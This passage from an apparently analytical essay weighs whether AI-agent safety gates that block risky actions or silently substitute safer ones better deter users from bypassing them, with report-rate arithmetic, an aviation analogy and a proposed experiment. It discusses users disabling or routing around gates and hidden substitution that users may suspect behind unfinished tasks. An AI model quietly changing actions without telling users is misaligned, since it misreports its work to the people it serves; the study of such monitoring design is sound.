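A blocked user has a good reason to complain. If the gate quietly substitutes an action that is almost as good, the user may not bother, leaving the faulty rule in place. Suppose 1,000 users each have one false intervention a day, and one bad rule causes 5% of them. If people report 20% of blocks but only 2% of substitutions, the developer gets ten reports a day about that rule with blocking and one with substitution. A developer who investigates after twenty reports would find the fault in two days with blocking and twenty with substitution.

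The model is also too optimistic because it leaves out unreported errors. Suppose one substitution in twenty causes a problem that takes two hours to trace, for example because a later program needed a file that the gate had moved. This adds an average of six minutes to each substitution, raising the total from two minutes to eight. If such problems occur more than once in fifteen substitutions, blocking takes less time. The model also doesn't cover substitute actions that do serious damage, as Cruise's pull-over did.

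Developers can avoid much of this by recording every substitution and checking a sample themselves. Lyons's team studies whether and when Auto GCAS interferes with pilots, and shares its findings so that others can improve the system. Interference is easier to detect in a fighter jet, because a pilot will almost certainly notice a 5 g pull-up. A software gate has to show the user what it changed, which brings back some of the irritation that substitution was supposed to remove.

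#### Complaints about quality instead of refusals

A user who receives a refusal knows that a gate caused the problem, but a user who gets a poor result from a substituted action may blame the agent and move to a competitor's product. The gate no longer protects that user, but counting only bypasses would miss this because no one switched the gate off, and substitution would look successful.

The complaints about Claude's unfinished tasks in November 2026 show how people can come to suspect hidden substitution, although nobody established that it was responsible. The complaints are evidence that people care about quality and honesty, but they don't show that people prefer refusals.

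The quality users will accept depends on the action. Zhou uses auto mode for all of his coding but goes back to approving each message when Claude reviews a colleague's work. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people because he doesn't like Claude acting on his behalf there. Both would probably welcome a gate that saves a message as a draft and dislike one that rewrites the message and sends it. Their choices also show that users sometimes make a gate stricter when they can do so for one kind of action at a time.

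#### Taking more risks

People may also rely too much on a fallback. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect Auto GCAS to save them might fly more aggressively, and that the arrows on the display could help them do so by showing how close they are to the limit. The researchers did not observe this behavior. Similarly, a developer might give a software agent access to a production database because the gate archives whatever the agent tries to delete. The gate would still be on, but the company would be exposed to every harmful action that the monitor misses.

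### What a direct comparison would need

None of these studies changes only what happens after a rejection while keeping the monitor the same and the users similar. The German surveys compare types of guard, Lyons and colleagues compare an automatic recovery with earlier warnings, and Anthropic compares auto mode with manual approval. Each supports part of the argument, but none can show how much substitution itself reduces bypassing.

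A developer of coding agents could test this by randomly assigning users to a gate that blocks, one that allows retries or one that substitutes a safe action, with the same monitor and threshold in each. The main measure would be the share of users who switch the gate off or write a rule that gets around it. The developer would also need to count harmful actions, unfinished tasks and users who leave for another product.

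The experiment would not have to be enormous. Suppose 25% of users bypass the blocking gate and the developer wants to detect a fall to 20% with substitution. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090 users.

Anthropic recruited nearly that many testers for its study of permission prompts, but paid testers working on someone else's code have little reason to bypass a gate. This experiment needs people with their own work to finish, and it has to run for weeks because frustration builds slowly.

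An experiment with a fixed threshold would not test one of the main objections, that designers will intervene more often because substitution disrupts users less than blocking does. In a second stage, the team responsible for each gate could adjust its threshold for several months. If the teams with substituting gates let false interventions rise until as many users bypass them as bypass the blocking gates, substitution will have made the gates more cautious without reducing bypassing.
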